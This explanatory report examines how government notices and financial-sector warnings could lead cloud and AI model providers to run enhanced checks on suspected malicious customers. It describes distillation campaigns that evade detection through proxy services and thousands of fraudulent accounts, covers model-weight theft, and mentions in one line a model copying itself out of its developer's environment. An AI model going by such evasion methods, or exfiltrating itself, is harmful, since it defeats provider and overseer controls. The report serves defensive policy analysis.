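# Government notices to cloud and AI model providers about suspected malicious customers

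## What these notices are, and who sends and receives them

A notice is any official communication that tells cloud providers or AI model developers about a suspected malicious customer, or about a pattern of behaviour typical of one. A government agency that suspects someone of misusing AI often has to work through the private company that rents the suspect computing power or sells them access to a model. Notices may be public documents for a whole industry or letters to a single firm. Some create a legal duty, while others only recommend action.

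Suppose an agency learns that a small software company is a front for a foreign military laboratory and rents AI chips from an American cloud provider. The agency does not know how many accounts the company holds, how much computing power it uses, or whether it has moved half its work to a competing provider. The provider has the billing records but no reason to doubt the name on them. A US advisory committee on telecommunications concluded in 2023 that no single entity can see the full range of an attacker's activity. *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products* (Kelly and Saade, 2025) reports a similar problem from the cloud industry, where a member of the paper's working group could see some malicious activity on a competitor's platform but could do nothing about it.

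An agency uses a notice to share what it knows with a provider. It is harder for the provider to share what it knows with the agency. Kelly and Saade advised against giving agencies a permanent seat in an information-sharing body for cloud companies, citing privacy statutes, constitutional protections and the risk that the public would mistake the body for a surveillance programme. They did want credible reports of abuse to pass in both directions. Still, in most cases the agency is likely to describe what to look for and leave the search to the provider.

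### Senders, recipients and customers

In the United States, the senders include the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign signals intelligence; the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps organisations defend their networks; and the FBI. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, differs from these agencies because it can require a licence for a transaction.

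Cloud providers rent out computing power, which regulations call infrastructure as a service, or IaaS. According to Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google Cloud held about two-thirds of the world market, so notices to a few companies can cover most of the world's rented computing power. These companies know more about how much computing a customer uses than about what the customer uses it for. Egan and Heim (2023), who proposed identity checks for large users of AI computing in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, pointed out that providers bill chips by the hour and know how the chips are networked together. Providers can learn this without reading the customer's data, which some of them cannot read anyway because they sell "confidential" computing designed to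 shut them out.

Model providers sell access to an AI model, directly or through a cloud platform or reseller. A model provider can examine the prompts and answers on its own service, unlike a cloud provider that rents out only chips.

Resellers buy services from cloud or AI model providers and sell them to their own customers. A cloud reseller typically knows who its subscribers are but cannot see what they do, according to Kelly and Saade; the provider it buys from can see the activity but may know little about the person responsible. A notice sent to only one of them may therefore miss the company that holds the relevant evidence. An account used for malicious activity may also belong to an innocent customer, because attackers take over other people's accounts.

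Know your customer, or KYC, refers to the rules or practices a business uses to establish who a customer is and who owns or controls it. The idea comes from banking. US law requires banks to identify customers and the people who really own them, assess their risk, monitor their accounts and report suspicious activity. A bank must look more closely at customers it rates as higher risk. Financial law calls this enhanced due diligence, and a cloud company would call it enhanced checks.

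Kelly and Saade distinguish customer identification, which happens when an account opens, from KYC, which manages risk for as long as the account lasts. People often use KYC to mean an identity check at sign-up, but the distinction matters here because a notice will often concern an account that is already open. At sign-up, a cloud provider that sees something odd may ask the customer to turn off software that hides their location, or to show a government identity document on camera. Occasionally it pays an outside firm for full verification. It can take the same steps later, when a notice arrives.

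A red flag is a sign that calls for further inquiry but doesn't prove wrongdoing. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) gives US agencies' list of indicators of large-scale model copying, which includes an account that runs day and night with no idle periods. Such an account could also belong to an insurer that processes claims overnight.

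### Three suspicions, and who could notice each

**Misuse of a model** means using an AI model to do harm. Allison and Triolo's examples are writing malicious code, scanning networks for weaknesses and tricking people into revealing passwords. The model provider is best placed to notice because the requests pass through its systems, although an attacker's requests may look the same as a security tester's. The cloud provider sees the virtual servers that attackers rent to make their traffic appear to come from inside the target's country. Attackers then abandon the accounts before anyone can investigate. One of the industry participants whom Kelly and Saade consulted called these workloads "very light and hard to detect". If an attacker trains their own model on rented chips, no model provider is involved, and the cloud provider sees only a large bill for chip time.

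**Copying through distillation.** Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs. A developer asks a strong model many questions, then trains a weaker model to produce similar answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. They object when a rival does it to their models without permission.

The fullest account by a company on the receiving end is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, attributed more than 16 million exchanges to three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, working through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That comes to fewer than 700 exchanges an account on average, which a busy programmer could produce without any ill intent. The copying became visible only when Anthropic compared accounts with one another and found shared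 payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of variations on the same prompt. (The attribution is Anthropic's own. It described its methods but did not publish the underlying records.)

So the model provider could notice distillation if enough of the traffic came through channels it can watch, but often too little does. Anthropic described proxy services that spread their accounts across its own service and third-party cloud platforms. One of them ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. In some cases Anthropic relied on industry partners who had seen the same actors on their platforms. A partner can also notice first. Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large volumes of data through OpenAI's interface.

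**Theft of weights** is the unauthorized copying of the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies them can run the model on other machines, outside the developer's control. Theft requires getting the file out of a protected system, whereas distillation, which produces a new model that imitates the original, requires only an account. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) says that distillation calls for "an entirely different set of defenses". *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the European Union's code of practice for providers of the most capable models also covers a model that copies itself out of its developer's environment.

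The model provider, or whoever runs its data centre, could notice the theft. Once the weights are gone, the model provider can't see what happens to them, and the next company with a chance to notice is whichever cloud provider rents the thief the chips to run them. That provider is badly equipped to do so. Egan and Heim note that training a large model and running one both take intensive computing power, so it is not always clear which a customer is doing. Telling a stolen model from a freely published one of similar size would be harder still. Of the three suspicions, this is probably the one for which a cloud provider most needs information from somebody else.

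### Five strengths of notice

An agency that decides to say something can do so with more or less force.

| Notice | Whom it binds | What follows if a provider ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| General alert about a pattern | Nobody | No penalty |
| Public advisory naming parties | Nobody, though the named parties suffer the publicity | No penalty for ignoring the advisory itself |
| Confidential notice to one provider | Usually nobody | No penalty for ignoring the letter itself, but possibly a heavier one if the provider goes on to break a rule |
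| Order imposing checks or conditions | The providers it addresses | A breach of the law, with penalties |
| Ban on serving a customer or class of customers | The providers within its scope; the customer loses the service | A breach of the law, with penalties |

A general alert describes conduct, and the reader has to work out who fits the description. Intelligence Community News' *NSA shares guidance on bulletproof hosting providers risk mitigation* describes one such document about "bulletproof" hosts, companies that knowingly lease internet infrastructure to criminals and do not respond to complaints in good faith. The suspects there were hosts, but an alert about customers takes the same form.

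A public advisory adds names. The leading example for AI is NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September advisory that accuses six companies. In August, NSA (2026) announced a joint warning about QTFY, a Chinese hacking group. A provider can search its customer records for a company's registered name, but the search will miss anything bought through a front or a proxy. A hacking group is unlikely to open an account under its own name, so the provider has to look for it using technical traces.

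Confidential notices are hard to study. The best documented come from export control, where BIS has published guidance on four kinds of letter and request that it uses to warn companies and universities about parties missing from its public lists. Arnold & Porter's *US Commerce Department Warns of Export Diversion Risks* (2024), a law firm's summary, sorts them by legal effect. Through "supplier list" letters, "red flag" letters and Project Guardian requests (to be alert to particular buyers or items), BIS asks the recipient to stop dealing with someone voluntarily, or to check more carefully before shipping. An "is informed" letter is also sent to an individual company, but it imposes a licence requirement, and a recipient that proceeds without the licence risks administrative or criminal penalties. Confidential notices can therefore be either advisory or binding, and the "is informed" letter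 belongs with the orders in the table.

The nearest American model for a ban is the "special measures" in a rule that the Commerce Department proposed for cloud companies in January 2024. Allison and Triolo say the draft would let the government force a provider to close a malicious foreign customer's account or refuse to open one. They trace the authority to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1970s law that is also the basis for US sanctions.

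### How a notice leads to checks

A provider that receives a notice may run enhanced checks because the law requires them, because the warning raises its legal exposure if it carries on as before, or only because the agency has persuaded it that checks are a good idea. Much of the argument about these notices depends on which of these reasons applies.

A notice can lead to legally required customer checks in two ways. It may be an order that demands the checks itself. Or a standing rule may already require checks on risky customers, in which case even a non-binding advisory can trigger the duty by changing the provider's view of the risk. Banks are subject to such a rule. Cloud providers were not when Egan and Heim wrote in 2023, because no US law required them to verify a customer's identity before granting access to advanced AI computing. The Commerce Department's attempt to create a requirement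 was still a proposal when Kelly and Saade reviewed it in February 2025. Without a standing rule, a notice can compel checks only if it is legally binding itself.

Legal exposure is the least obvious of the three routes, and export control shows how it works. Nobody fines a company for disregarding a Project Guardian request. But Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Issues Guidance Regarding Expectations for Companies and Universities*, another law firm's account, explains that a company that proceeds without a licence and without adequately resolving the red flag gives BIS an "aggravating factor" for any later enforcement action. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Suggests Exporters Use New Screening Database to Minimize Russia Risks* (2024) goes further for red-flag letters, referring to a "duty to evaluate". Such letters can fairly be called voluntary, but the recipient can no longer claim not to have known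 about the red flag.

A warning makes a violation worse, but if no rule forbids a cloud provider to serve a certain customer, serving that customer after a warning is not a violation. Egan and Heim observed that in 2023, US export controls restricted the sale of advanced chips to China but not the renting of the same chips through the cloud. A red-flag letter about a customer who only rented chips would therefore have had little legal force.

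That leaves persuasion, which has some force. Cloud providers already have procedures for handling outside reports of abuse. A report triggers an investigation, which can lead to closer scrutiny, limits on the account, suspension or closure. Kelly and Saade assume that no legitimate provider wants criminals on its platform, but they also describe competing pressures on providers, which want to sign customers up without friction and have promised to respect their privacy.

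How readily a notice persuades a provider to act will depend on who is being harmed. A model provider hardly needs persuading when a rival is copying its own product. Anthropic, for example, was already investigating and strengthening its account checks in February 2026, seven months before the joint advisory. A cloud provider that rents chips to someone running another company's stolen weights has less reason to act, because the customer is paying, the loss falls on someone else, and the provider probably cannot confirm the accusation from its own records. Persuasion therefore looks weakest where the provider depends most on being told, and it can be expected to achieve nothing with a bulletproof host.

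## How official warnings trigger enhanced checks in finance

An advisory has force for US banks because they are already required to run an anti-money-laundering programme. According to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026), the programme must include internal controls, independent testing, a compliance officer, staff training and continuing checks on customers in proportion to risk.

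The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, administers the main statute (the Bank Secrecy Act) and issues most American warnings. Warnings about whole countries come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing.

| Mechanism | Issuer | Threshold | Duty of a US bank | Deadline |
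|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory with red flags | FinCEN | None in law | No new duty, but the bank must report transactions that it has reason to suspect | Usually 30 days after the bank detects the facts |
| Section 314(a) request | FinCEN, for itself or for investigators | Credible evidence of money laundering or terrorism | Search records and report matches | Two weeks |
| Section 311 finding and special measure | FinCEN, using the Treasury's powers | Reasonable grounds to conclude that the target is a "primary money laundering concern" | Keep extra records, or refuse or restrict accounts | Set in each rule |
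| Country list | FATF | FATF's judgement that a country's controls have strategic deficiencies | Take the list into account; national law may demand more | None for US banks |

### Red flags and suspicious activity reports

In its advisories and alerts, FinCEN describes how a type of crime works and lists signs of it that a bank might see. A 2023 alert, for example, dealt with "pig butchering", in which criminals befriend people online and talk them into fake cryptocurrency investments. One red flag was a customer with no history of using cryptocurrency suddenly trying to convert a large sum into it, which many honest first-time investors also do.

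A bank is legally required to file a suspicious activity report on a transaction of $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that the customer is trying to evade the Bank Secrecy Act, or that the transaction has no lawful purpose the bank can discover. It must file within 30 days of first detecting the facts, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. An advisory matters because it can give a bank "reason to suspect" a customer. A bank that received the 2023 alert and ignored a customer who closely fitted it would have trouble arguing that it had no reason to suspect them.

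Even press coverage may be enough to trigger enhanced checks. FinCEN's *Imposition of Special Measure Regarding Huione Group* (2025), a rule against a Cambodian payments conglomerate, discusses $35 million in proceeds from a cryptocurrency theft at DMM, a Japanese exchange. The money reached Huione before anyone had publicly blamed North Korea, but the theft was widely known. FinCEN wrote that it would expect US institutions to monitor for red flags connecting transactions to a theft that prominent.

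FinCEN uses advisories to collect information as well as share it. All banks file their reports on the same electronic form, and FinCEN usually asks them to enter a key term from the advisory in a set field so that analysts can find every report that responds to it.

A statutory safe harbour protects the bank and its staff from liability to the customer for filing a report or for not telling the customer about it, although courts have disagreed on whether the bank must have acted in good faith. This protection does not settle whether the bank was entitled to close the account.

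The bank must not tell the customer that a report exists, because a suspect who knew could move the money or destroy evidence. This secrecy also prevents innocent customers from correcting mistakes, since they don't know they have been reported.

### Searching for a named suspect under section 314(a)

When investigators know a suspect's name and address but not where he banks, Section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 lets them ask thousands of financial institutions at once. Federal, state, local and European Union law enforcement agencies can make these requests, as can FinCEN. The requester must certify that it has credible evidence of money laundering or terrorist financing. In a money-laundering case, it must also certify that the matter is significant and that ordinary methods have failed to find the information, according to FinCEN's *Requirement for Information Sharing Between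 Government Agencies and Financial Institutions*.

FinCEN then posts the names, addresses and other identifying details on a secure portal, normally every two weeks. It can also make emergency requests between the regular lists, according to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that bank examiners use. Each bank searches for accounts that the suspect has held in the past 12 months and for transactions outside an account in the past six months. The bank has two weeks to report a match and does not reply if it finds nothing.

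A match gives the investigator only a lead, and FinCEN (2025) stressed in a fact sheet that the investigator still needs a subpoena or another legal power to get the documents. The rule does not require the bank to close or restrict the account or to run enhanced checks, and the bank must not tell the customer about the request. In practice, a bank that finds a match will probably review the customer anyway, because its standing duties still apply. By September 2025, FinCEN had processed 8,125 requests, of which 7,239 concerned money laundering and 886 terrorism.

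The programme costs the government about $1.1 million a year in staff and costs the banks much more. FinCEN estimated that 12,726 institutions each receive about 116 requests a year, with roughly five names per request. It estimated that the searches and record-keeping take an average institution 44 hours a year and cost about $67 million in total. That works out to more than $100,000 per name. The estimate assumes that each institution spends four minutes on each name. FinCEN raised that figure to 32 minutes in 2022 after hearing from banks, but returned to four in 2025 because it believed that most searches were automated and most results were clear.

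Six of the eight organisations that commented on FinCEN's programme in 2025 asked for more identifying details in the requests, to reduce false matches. One suggested that investigators should supply the same details that banks must collect from their customers. A small credit union added that its matching software was expensive and still left staff with names to check by hand. The commenters want a lighter burden, and FinCEN found too little data in their comments to change its estimate, but the comments suggest that false matches are a problem even in an industry with good identity records.

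### Findings and special measures under section 311

Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act lets FinCEN control how American banks deal with a foreign bank that FinCEN cannot examine itself, such as one in Cambodia. FinCEN can apply the section to a foreign country, a foreign financial institution, a class of transactions or a type of account.

FinCEN must first find that "reasonable grounds exist for concluding" that the target is of "primary money laundering concern". This standard is much lower than the one for a criminal conviction, and the evidence can include information that FinCEN does not publish. FinCEN must also consult the Secretary of State and the Attorney General. It considers how much criminals use the institution, how much legitimate business the institution does, and whether the action would be enough to guard against the crime. When choosing a special measure, FinCEN consults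 more agencies, including the Federal Reserve, and considers further questions, such as what other countries have done, what the measure would cost American banks, and whether it would disrupt international payments.

Most of the special measures concern correspondent accounts, which banks hold with one another to make payments in places where they have no branch. A foreign bank that wants to move US dollars needs its own correspondent account or access to another bank's. The following table lists the five measures and FinCEN's reasons for accepting or rejecting each for Huione.

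| Measure | What it can require | FinCEN's view in the Huione case |
|---|---|---|
| One | Records and reports on transactions, including the names and addresses of those involved | Shell companies could hide the real parties |
| Two | Information on who really owns accounts that foreigners hold in the United States | The problem did not involve such accounts |
| Three and four | Information on the foreign bank's customers who use payable-through or correspondent accounts | Huione reached the dollar through layers of other institutions, so the checks would be expensive and might still fail |
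| Five | Conditions on correspondent and payable-through accounts, or a ban on them | Conditions would be too weak; FinCEN chose a ban |

Measures one to four in effect order enhanced checks, and they do little against a customer that is good at hiding its identity. FinCEN's argument against them would apply equally to an AI laboratory that buys access through proxies.

### Huione Group, from finding to ban

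FinCEN's *Special Measure Regarding Huione Group* (2025), published on 5 May, contained both the bureau's finding and a proposed ban. Huione's businesses included a payment company, a cryptocurrency exchange and an online marketplace where scammers could buy equipment and money-laundering services. FinCEN calculated that the group had received at least $4 billion in criminal proceeds between August 2021 and January 2025. It attributed at least $37 million to North Korean thefts, at least $36 million to cryptocurrency investment scams and about $300 million to other online scams. These three categories make up less than a tenth of the total, and FinCEN relied partly on non-public information, so outsiders can check only part of the case.

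The public had 30 days to comment. Huione Pay, the payment company, asked through a law firm for more time and got another 14 days. In its comment of 18 June, it claimed that it was independent of the group and had hired consultants to repair its compliance. FinCEN replied that the company had offered no evidence of its independence, and refused a second extension. The final rule came out on 16 October and took effect on 17 November 2025, a little over six months after the finding. Some foreign banks have challenged section 311 findings in court.

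American banks may no longer hold a correspondent account for Huione. They must also take reasonable steps to avoid processing its payments through anyone else's account. This second requirement matters more because Huione had no direct dollar accounts with American banks. If an American bank knows or has reason to believe that a foreign bank serves Huione, it must tell the foreign bank that Huione may not use its account with the American bank, and keep a record of the notice. Banks must also screen payments for Huione's name. FinCEN expected most of the extra work to be adding the name to existing screening software.

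One commenter wanted the ban to cover any business under Huione's direct or indirect control. FinCEN declined, reasoning that banks would find this definition burdensome and would probably misidentify companies. It also rejected a proposal to name successor companies explicitly because it thought the rule already covered them adequately.

Eight months later, FinCEN changed its position on successors. *Definition of Huione Group* (2026), a proposal published in June, would add a company called H-Pay "and any successor entity" to the definition. According to the proposal, H-Pay had taken over Huione Pay's business. Cambodia's central bank had listed H-Pay as a licensed payment company by June 2025, one month after the finding and five months before the ban took effect. By November, H-Pay's signs had replaced the old ones at Huione Pay's headquarters and several branches, and a Huione Pay hotline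 had directed a journalist to H-Pay's app.

A six-month public procedure gives an accused company a chance to respond, but it also gives a guilty company time to move its business to another company that screening software doesn't list. FinCEN has faster powers for some cases. Chambers' *Section 311 Action Against Huione Group* recounts that in January 2023 FinCEN acted against Bitzlato, a cryptocurrency exchange with Russian links, under a law that let it skip rulemaking. In 2025, FinCEN used another fast procedure against three Mexican institutions.

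### Country lists

FATF updates two lists three times a year. Countries on the "grey" list have weaknesses in their controls and have agreed to fix them on a timetable. Countries on the "black" list have more serious weaknesses. In June 2026 the black list consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

FATF (2026) asks governments to consider the information in its grey list when they assess risk, but it does not call for enhanced due diligence on the listed countries. For black-listed countries, FATF's *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* (2026) calls for enhanced due diligence and, in the most serious cases, countermeasures. Myanmar is subject only to enhanced due diligence. The countermeasures against North Korea include ending correspondent relationships with its banks and closing their foreign branches. In June, FATF warned that it would consider countermeasures against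 Myanmar unless the country made progress by October. National Law Review reports that in October FATF moved the deadline to February 2027.

FATF does not regulate banks, so the effect of a listing depends on national law. When FATF took Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco off the grey list on 30 October 2026, FinCEN told American institutions they should consider FATF's stance when reviewing their procedures, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). A grey listing does not require an American bank to run enhanced checks on every customer from the country, and removal does not clear any customer of suspicion.

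In February 2026, British law went much further. HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) explains that regulated firms had to apply enhanced checks to every customer established in any of the 25 countries then on either list. So a bank in London had to run the checks on a company incorporated in Monaco, while a bank in New York reading the same FATF document could decide for itself. The British rules define "established". A company counts if it is incorporated in the country or has its main place of business there, and a person counts if they are resident there, but not merely because they were born there.

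### What enhanced due diligence consists of

The same British regulations contain a fairly complete list of steps. An example of a customer is a yacht broker that is incorporated in a listed country and banks in London.

- **Ownership and purpose.** The bank collects more information about the broker and about the people who own or control it, including any who stand behind other companies. It asks what the broker will use the account for.

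- **Source of funds and wealth.** It finds out where the money in the account comes from, and separately how the owners became rich. It asks the reasons for particular transactions.

- **Senior approval.** A senior manager has to agree to open the account, or to keep it open. This puts a named person's judgement behind the decision and takes it away from the employee who earns commission on the broker's business.

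- **Continuing monitoring.** The bank reviews the account more often and picks out patterns of transactions for closer examination.

The steps apply to both existing and new customers. HM Treasury lets firms adjust the depth of each step to the risk and start with their riskiest customers, but they may not skip any step. American law has no comparably broad list of steps for every customer from a listed country, but it requires enhanced due diligence for the correspondent accounts of certain foreign banks.

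### How much the warnings achieve

Country lists are the easiest mechanism to study because the dates are public, so economists can compare a country before and after it is listed. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) used records from SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. It found that grey-listed countries received up to 7 to 10% fewer payments from abroad, with no change in the number they sent. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, looked at 89 emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017 and estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of national income on average.

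The second figure is very large, and I would not rely on its exact size. FATF tends to list countries whose institutions are already weak, and weak institutions deter investors whether or not the country is listed. Kida and Paetzold used a machine-learning method to choose which other economic factors to control for, but this helps only with measured factors. Still, both studies found effects in the same direction, even though FATF does not ask for enhanced checks on grey-listed countries. Banks and investors evidently react more strongly than FATF requests, partly because some national laws, like Britain's, require them to. Neither study can establish whether the missing payments were criminal.

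There is less evidence on named targets. In an analysis cited by FinCEN, the blockchain research firm Global Ledger traced more than $10 billion in one cryptocurrency through Huione's wallets between 1 May and 17 June 2025. Nearly all of that period fell after the finding but before the ban, so the analysis can't show whether the ban worked, though it suggests that public naming alone did not stop the business.

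The US Government Accountability Office surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies for *Opportunities Exist to Increase Law Enforcement Use of Bank Secrecy Act Reports* (2020). An estimated 72% had used reports filed under the Act, such as suspicious activity reports, in investigations between 2015 and 2018. This figure counts investigators who used any of the reports, so they may never have opened most of them. In a 2018 survey of its members, the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, found that law enforcement followed up on a median of about 4% of suspicious activity reports. The true rate of use is probably higher, because banks hear only about the follow-ups that involve them. The two results are compatible, since investigators value the database as a whole while most individual reports lead to no follow-up that the bank can see.

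### De-risking

A bank can avoid the cost of enhanced checks by refusing the customers who need them. Regulators call it de-risking when a bank drops a whole group, such as money-transfer firms that serve one country. Egan and Heim cite an estimate by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products, that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. A small charity or remittance company may bring a bank less revenue than its checks cost. Banks also have a reason to refuse customers because supervisors can fine them for serving a money launderer, but rarely for turning away an honest customer.

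The US Treasury concluded in its *De-Risking Strategy* (2023) that profitability was the main factor in banks' decisions to drop customers. If so, telling banks not to overreact will have limited effect, because they don't see dropping an unprofitable customer as an overreaction.

FATF wrote in June 2026 that its standards "do not envisage" cutting off entire classes of customers, and asked countries not to disrupt humanitarian aid, legitimate charities or money that migrants send home. FinCEN also cautions against dropping customers indiscriminately. National Law Review advises banks to work out their exposure to a listed country and record the reasons for their decisions, rather than act on the listing alone.

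American policy changed more sharply in 2025. Federal bank regulators stopped examining banks for "reputation risk", the chance that a customer might bring bad publicity. Critics had blamed the concept for pushing banks to drop lawful but unpopular businesses. In August President Trump signed an order, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, that told regulators to remove reputation risk from their guidance and to look for banks that had refused customers over politics, religion or lawful business activities. In October FinCEN and the bank regulators confirmed, in answers to common questions about suspicious activity reports, that a bank need not document every decision not to file one. That reduces the paperwork involved in keeping a doubtful customer. The fair banking order does less to help a remittance company that its bank finds too expensive to check.

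The danger with notices about AI is that providers warned about six Chinese companies will refuse to serve any start-up with a Chinese founder. They could do this without being told to if they believe that checking such customers costs more than their business is worth.

### What carries over to computing

Agencies don't need banking law to publish red flags, and US agencies already publish them for AI. A bank that reads an advisory knows that it may have to file a report and that an examiner may later ask what it did. It also needs a licence, which a regulator can take away. Cloud and model providers, by contrast, need no comparable licence and have no supervisor to check how they dealt with a notice.

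Supervision seems to matter more than the text of the law. Egan and Heim write that American regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few institutions complied. Then a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports. A customer-checking law for computing could also see little compliance in its first decade if nobody had the staff to enforce it.

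The section 314(a) search is probably the most useful design to copy. An agency that suspects a company is a front could send the company's details to every large provider. Only providers with a match would reply, and the agency would learn nothing about their other customers. Requiring the agency to certify that it has credible evidence would discourage speculative searches, and investigators would still need a separate legal power to obtain the account records.

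Official warnings would work less well for cloud providers than for banks, because banks have verified their customers' names, addresses and dates of birth for decades, while a cloud provider may have little more than an email address and a payment card. Egan and Heim propose that providers collect proof of incorporation, lists of directors, and the nationality and identity numbers of beneficial owners, which would fill part of this gap. But their scheme would apply only to customers who use enough computing power to train the most advanced models. It would miss a laboratory that copies a model through thousands of small accounts, and perhaps a developer who splits a large training project between providers, much as bank customers have split cash deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit. In these cases, an agency would do better to circulate payment details and network addresses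 than company names, though innocent customers sometimes have the same details too.

Warnings may be more likely to arrive in time in computing than in finance. FATF's president said in The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List* that stolen money in Thailand can leave the financial system within three to five minutes, while victims take an average of 20 hours to realise what has happened. A two-week search is too slow to stop that. It could still catch a training run that lasts for months, and a provider can cut off a customer's computing power at any point. Copying a model through its public interface might be over sooner.

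A provider that finds something suspicious also has no standard way to report it. Banks have a single form, one agency that receives it, a safe harbour against lawsuits and a rule on what they may tell the customer. Without equivalents, each cloud or AI provider has to decide whom to contact, how much it can disclose under privacy law, and whether to warn the account holder. Two providers that serve the same suspect could easily send incompatible reports to different agencies, or send nothing.

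## Issuing an advisory that recommends checks

US agencies can publish warnings about AI customers without any new law. An agency needs statutory power to fine a company or cancel its contracts, but it can state what it believes is true as part of its ordinary work. It must not disclose information the law protects, such as another company's trade secrets. CISA also has an explicit mandate under the Homeland Security Act to share information about cyber threats with private companies.

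CISA can issue binding cybersecurity directives to federal civilian agencies, but it can only make requests of AI companies. In December 2024, it required the agencies to identify certain cloud accounts and make their settings meet a common standard, according to the notice reproduced in Cal Poly's *US CERT Current Activity*. When CISA and its partners published a warning about Chinese hackers in 2025, they used the words "strongly urge", and the agency's acting director used the same words to AI companies in September 2026.

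An advisory cannot make a provider verify a customer's identity, close an account or hand over records. The Stored Communications Act generally prevents cloud and communications companies from volunteering customer records to the government, so investigators need a subpoena or a court order. CISA can issue subpoenas, but only to find the owners of vulnerable devices in critical infrastructure so that it can warn them.

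### From a company's complaint to a White House memorandum

The government made its accusations about distillation after the companies made theirs. Anthropic disclosed the 24,000 fraudulent accounts on 23 February 2026. It attributed over 13 million of the more than 16 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 (less than 1%) to DeepSeek.

Anthropic said that request metadata led it to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. It caught MiniMax while the copying was still going on and compared the timing with the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

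This is better evidence of who was asking the questions than of how they used the answers, because Anthropic could see its own service but not anybody's training runs. An Anthropic employee named Klein told Fox News that the company could not precisely quantify how much the laboratories had gained, though he called the gains "substantial". Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the matter, and it used the disclosure to argue for export controls on chips. In the same month, OpenAI wrote to members of a House committee that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil its models.

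The White House responded on 23 April with a memorandum known as NSTM-4, signed by Michael Kratsios, the director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy. He addressed it to the heads of federal departments and agencies. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* lists four commitments:

- to share information with US AI companies about the tactics and the actors involved
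- to help companies coordinate their defences
- to develop best practices with industry
- to explore ways of holding foreign actors accountable

Kratsios described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities based mainly in China but named no companies, as Defense One's *China has 'deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns' to steal US AI models* notes. He also conceded that distilled models don't match the performance of the originals. A commentary in Lawfare welcomed the speed of the response but called the planned actions underwhelming. That criticism seems fair, since the memorandum gave providers nothing they could search for in their records.

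The next day, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn their foreign counterparts about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax by name, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Anthropic had already accused these three laboratories, and it also accused Alibaba in June. In July, administration officials publicly accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model, and the Treasury Secretary threatened to sanction companies that did this. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reported that in the same week, however, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's.

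### The September advisory

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies alleged that since at least late 2024 these companies had sent millions of requests to American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and had extracted billions of tokens (fragments of words that a model reads and writes). The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development work.

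The agencies described the evasion as organised and well funded. Besides proxy services like those Anthropic had described, the companies allegedly used shared pools of paid accounts and spread their requests across several providers.

The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which does not claim that the government controlled them. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports the agencies' position that Beijing tacitly encouraged the campaigns without direction from political leaders. In American intelligence reports, "likely" conventionally means a probability of 55 to 80%. If the agencies used the word that way, they allowed a 20 to 45% chance that the government was unaware.

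They recommended three immediate actions to US AI companies:

1. **Detect and mitigate.** Providers should look for unusual prompts, accounts and networks, and in particular for subscriptions whose usage is out of proportion to their type, new accounts that reach maximum usage at once, and individual accounts with the traffic of a large business. Help Net Security adds that the agencies want stronger identity verification.
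2. **Alter responses.** Providers should subtly change the answers they give to suspected distillers, to make them less useful for training. The agencies advised against telling the suspects, which creates a problem for innocent customers that a later section takes up.
3. **Share intelligence.** Model providers, cloud platforms and resellers should compare what they see.

None of the three involves a provider reporting a match to the government, which is the purpose of a section 314(a) request to banks. A provider can do more with the behavioural signs than with the names, because the six allegedly hid behind intermediaries and Anthropic already refused to sell to companies in China or to their subsidiaries abroad. The names mainly inform the public and put pressure on the companies and Beijing.

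### How far outsiders can check the claims

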